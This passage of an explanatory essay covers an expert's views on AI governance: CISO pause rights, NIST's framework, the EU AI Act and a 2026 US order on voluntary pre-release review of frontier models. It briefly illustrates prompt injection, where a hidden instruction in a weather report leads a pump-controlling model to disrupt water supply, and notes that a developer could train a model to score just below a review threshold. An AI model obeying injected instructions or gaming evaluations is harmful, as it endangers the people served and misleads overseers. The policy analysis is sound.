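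If the insurer's CISO uses the right to pause the claims model during a flood, thousands of customers may wait longer for money. A CISO who gets blamed for breaches but not for late payments will be tempted to pause too often. Kelley's shared measures of success are meant to solve this problem. Kolsky's grounds for a pause also concern security, so the CISO would have no grounds to stop a model that rejected valid claims from one district if it had a clear identity, approved privileges and a complete log. Legal or compliance staff would need a similar right to pause a model that makes unfair or unlawful decisions.

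The proposal is compatible with Kelley's because her review covers the decision to launch, while a right to pause covers later changes, such as a system drifting or an agent acquiring new access. The proposal also suggests a way to settle disagreements in the review. If the insurer's CISO objects and the head of claims wants to go ahead, the head of claims can accept the risk in writing, within limits the board sets. The company then has a record of who accepted the risk if the model leaks a customer's medical records.

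## What does she want from laws, standards and executive orders?

In early 2024, when the European Union and the United States were both working on AI guidelines, Kelley told Compliance Week that she hoped new regulation would give companies adopting AI "very strong guidelines and guardrails". She wanted each company to be able to apply the requirements in a way that made sense for it, and she hoped the rules wouldn't hinder innovation.

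These hopes can conflict. A rule that lets each company comply in its own way leaves room for new products, but it also lets a reluctant company do very little. Kelley didn't say how regulators should balance these hopes, and she didn't name a particular law. She came closer to an answer in June 2026, when she commented on a voluntary US program.

### The rules she was waiting for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) gives companies the most freedom. NIST developed it following a 2020 act of Congress, according to the agency's overview, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2025). *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the framework's four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing. The insurer with the claims model would govern by deciding who is responsible for the model, and map by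 working out whom it affects and what could go wrong. It would measure by testing for those problems, and manage by fixing them in order of priority.

According to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework's current revision follows the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

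The EU AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on a system's risk and type. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a loan. A bank's lending model would need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and protection against attack. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

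US federal AI policy has changed direction more than once through executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework to supersede state AI laws that his administration considered restrictive, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Kelley doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the NIST AI RMF by name or on the 2023 order.

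She did comment on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to let the government examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before release. In April Anthropic had announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington".

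### What gives a voluntary program its force

Kelley said voluntary security programs can work, "but only when they create real accountability", and supported this with four examples from cybersecurity. Alger published her statement in *Trump Signs Executive Order for Oversight of AI Models, Security Experts Discuss* (2026) on the day Trump signed the order.

Kelley's first example was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. She said this began largely as voluntary cooperation and became more effective when organizations added clear reporting channels, response timelines, safe harbor language and public accountability. Safe harbor language is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A timeline helps because the maker knows when the researcher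 may go public if it does nothing.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a federal panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Kelley said such reviews don't regulate directly but can create pressure, shared lessons and concrete recommendations. In 2024, for example, the Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into US officials' email accounts, and Microsoft accepted responsibility. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. The dismissals, which Kelley didn't mention, weaken her example because the government could stop the Board's work by removing its members.

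Her other two examples are NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organizations manage security risks, and its Secure Software Development Framework, which sets out practices for writing software with fewer flaws. Both are voluntary in many contexts, but Kelley said they "gain teeth" when procurement teams, auditors, insurers, customers and regulators start expecting them. For example, a small software company can ignore secure-development practices until a hospital refuses to sign a contract without them.

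In all four examples, people outside the company can see what it has done and respond. That is harder with an unreleased AI model. Researchers can buy most software and look for flaws, but they can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. Kelley chose programs she thinks worked and gave no figures for how much harm they prevented, so her examples show how voluntary programs can succeed, but not how often.

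### Why a review before release is only one checkpoint

Kelley thought a government review could be useful as "one checkpoint". But she said risks change after release, especially when companies connect a model to agents, code execution, company data, identity systems or critical infrastructure. She said a review has to account for how a company deploys the model, what the model can access, how much autonomy it has and which guardrails the company enforces.

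Suppose a water utility uses a model to summarize weather reports. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a report, the worst likely result is a bad summary. If the utility also lets the model adjust its pumps, the same instruction could interrupt the water supply. Requiring an engineer to approve every adjustment would reduce that risk. The model is the same in each case, so testing it alone can't show how the risk differs.

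Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, was more confident about testing before release. He told SC Media that 30 days was enough because the review would assess known categories of risk: bioweapons, hacking and foreign policy threats. This is compatible with Kelley's view, because she was concerned with what happens when companies give a model new powers later. A test before release could reveal that a model can write effective malware, which makes it dangerous whatever a utility connects it to.

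Meinke and Kelley also gave different lengths for the review. Kelley said 90 days, but the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model early, so the public release may be later still.

The longer period comes from a draft that Trump abandoned in May, according to Tom's Hardware. SC Media reported that the government originally wanted 90 days and the industry wanted 14. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that David Sacks, who advised on the order from outside the White House, secured the shorter period. PBS suggested that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. Two other experts in Alger's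 article also mentioned 90 days, so Kelley may have been responding to the draft or to early accounts of it. Her argument doesn't depend on the number, since neither period covers what companies do with a model after release.

### Her six conditions and the signed order

Kelley's "big question" was whether the order would help establish a durable process for assessing safety. She named six things such a process should include, but didn't compare the order with them. The table does so using the official text.

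| Kelley's condition | What the signed order provides |
|---|---|
| Independent testing | Federal agencies assess models. No outside testers have a guaranteed role. |
| Clear risk thresholds | Agencies set a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities, using a classified process. |
| Disclosure obligations | None for developers. Nondisclosure rules protect what they show the government. |
| Post-release monitoring | None. |
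| Incident reporting | None. A voluntary clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities. |
| Meaningful consequences | None for a developer that releases a model with unacceptable risks. |

The order comes closest on the first two. Federal agencies are independent of the developers, which is better than having companies evaluate their own models. But the National Security Agency (NSA) helps develop the test, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside experts can catch the agency's errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step could be hard to fit into a 30-day review.

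The threshold also does less than Kelley asked for. It determines which models the government will ask to examine, not which are too dangerous to release. A developer could submit a model, wait the 30 days and release it whatever the reviewers found. The threshold is also narrower than Meinke's list of risks, because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall below it.

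An earlier voluntary arrangement came closer to meeting her condition on monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers.

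The order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter hackers, but it doesn't press developers to fix unsafe models. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that by July 2026 the government had acted outside the order to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that joining the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Such pressure may work, but without a public threshold, companies can't easily predict when they will face it.

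### Could the order have gone further?

Robert Costello, chief digital and information officer at Merlin Group, called the review period "a tremendously positive step". He told Security magazine that it gives the government a meaningful window to assess new models and work with the cybersecurity industry on concerns before they become problems. An expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* saw an advantage for developers too, because no single lab bears the burden of scrutiny alone if the government coordinates reviews across companies.

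Kelley's list can obscure Costello's valid point that a review can reduce risk even if the public never hears what it found. For example, patients are safer if reviewers find that a model can exploit a flaw in hospital software and the hospital fixes the flaw before the model's release. Kelley worried that without her conditions the process "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk". Which of them is right depends partly on what reviewers find and whether anyone acts on it.

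Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurance company Cowbell, doubted that the government could do the reviewing, saying it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate frontier models at the pace of AI development. He proposed a consortium in which the labs contribute money, talent and technical resources and the government provides regulatory authority and enforcement. He modeled it on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident and which, he said, became more rigorous than regulators alone. A consortium could supply the testers Kelley wants, but it would need safeguards against influence from the labs that fund it.

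Staffing is also a problem for the order. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the administration was proposing large cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has several tasks under the order. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the vulnerability clearinghouse it leads.

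The law may also limit what a president can require. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told Security magazine that a voluntary review was "the legal ceiling" without Congress, because existing national security statutes offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. NPR likewise reported that any regulation would have to come from Congress. If so, it is a little unfair to fault the order for lacking mandatory disclosure or penalties for companies that don't submit their models. But that limit doesn't explain why outside testing, monitoring after release and incident reports are also missing, since developers could have agreed to these voluntarily, just as they could agree to the review.

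Kelley's examples suggest that buyers could also put pressure on developers. If federal agencies, banks and hospitals bought only models that had been through a credible review, developers would have a commercial reason to take part. Hogue-Spears considers it an open question whether Congress will link review to government purchasing or export approvals. Congress could also act more directly by passing the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

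### The secret framework

Some companies cooperated before the government had finished its rules. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to join them.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which would cover how companies submit models, how the government protects them and how the two sides choose trusted partners. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went over the finished framework with invited companies. Three sources told Axios that the White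 House didn't plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and publishing the steps for submitting a model or the criteria for choosing partners wouldn't reveal the questions. A White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

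The secrecy favors companies that were included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The secrecy may also slow defenders. Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, had warned in June that classified tests, nondisclosure rules and limited early access would delay getting the models to people who could use them to protect systems.

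By 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). A week later the White House still hadn't released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that NIST write them.

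Kelley expects customers, insurers and auditors to hold companies to voluntary programs, but they can't do that if they haven't seen the rules. If a developer tells a hospital that its model went through the federal review, the hospital can't know what reviewers tested, what they found or whether the developer fixed any problems.
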